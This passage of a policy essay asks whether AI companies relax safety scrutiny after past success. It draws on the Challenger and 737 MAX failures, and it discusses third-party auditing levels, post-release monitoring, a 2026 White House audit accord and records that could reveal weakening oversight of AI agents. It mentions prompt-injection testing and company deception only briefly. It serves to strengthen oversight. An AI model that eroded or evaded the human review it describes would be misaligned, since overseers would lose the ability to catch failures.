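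Past success can also mislead developers when they rely on it in a new setting. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing argued to regulators that a flight-control system for the 737 MAX had already worked well in a military tanker, although the airliner's version differed in important ways. An AI company would make a similar mistake if it let an agent send emails because the agent had summarized them well.

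Some evidence also counts against Rehberger's claim. Google tested Carbon against prompt injection and reported that none of the attacks in one benchmark succeeded. This does not cover attacks that nobody has invented yet, but it is better evidence than a lack of complaints. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in 2026 without having suffered a catastrophe, so it did not treat past success as proof of safety. Rehberger identifies a real temptation and a plausible trend, but proving the trend would require figures on how much human oversight companies have removed.

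### What outside auditors could add

Developers now publish far more about their models than NASA told the public about its O-rings. Anthropic disclosed the problem with Opus 4.6's evaluation in its own report, and several companies have let METR or AISI examine their models. Google (2026) describes reviews before each launch and continuous monitoring afterwards, using automated systems and staff. A description like this does not show how many people do the work, or whether that number falls once the company turns to the next model.

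Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors check such claims using confidential information. They define four levels of assurance. Auditors at the first level, which they call the peak of current practice, rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge a particular system. At the second level, auditors see more private information and examine the company as a whole. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, and only at the fourth could auditors rule out serious deception by the company.

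Brundage and colleagues' proposal also covers the period after release. A model's software and its users keep changing, so an accurate audit finding can become misleading "within days or weeks". They therefore want each audit to state its assumptions and to expire when those no longer hold. A major release or a serious incident would trigger a new review, and automated checks would run between reviews.

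Kroll and colleagues are more skeptical, warning that audits of individual models can become rituals that companies perform without knowing whether they reduce risk. NASA's experience supports them, because the agency's formal readiness review for Challenger's last flight did not stop the launch. Brundage and colleagues share some of this concern and propose a separate body to supervise the auditors. They also point out that developers can currently influence when outside assessments happen, what they cover and whether anyone publishes the results.

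The US government has now asked for audits too. On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check.

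### Records that would settle the question

The Rogers Commission obtained staffing figures, problem reports and memos, and could use them to show that NASA's scrutiny had declined. An auditor could look for the same kind of evidence at an AI company.

| Record | What a decline in scrutiny would look like |
| --- | --- |
| Hours that staff spend testing and monitoring each model | Hours fall after release while use grows |
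| Log of anomalies and what staff did about each | Staff accept more anomalies without fixing or explaining them |
| Changes to internal reporting rules, with reasons | Staff have to report less because the model has a new label |
| Tests repeated after each patch | Staff run fewer tests without showing that the rest are unnecessary |
| Share of an agent's actions that a person approves | The share falls although no new test supports the change |

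No single record would be enough to show that scrutiny had relaxed. Staff hours might fall because software had taken over routine checks, and a log might contain fewer anomalies because nobody was looking for them. An auditor could test for relaxed scrutiny by planting a few known faults in the data that staff monitor and measuring how long staff take to notice them, both before a release and six months after it.

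An auditor could also ask managers and engineers separately how likely a serious failure is. Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. A gap that wide at an AI company would be a warning sign even if all its models had performed well so far.
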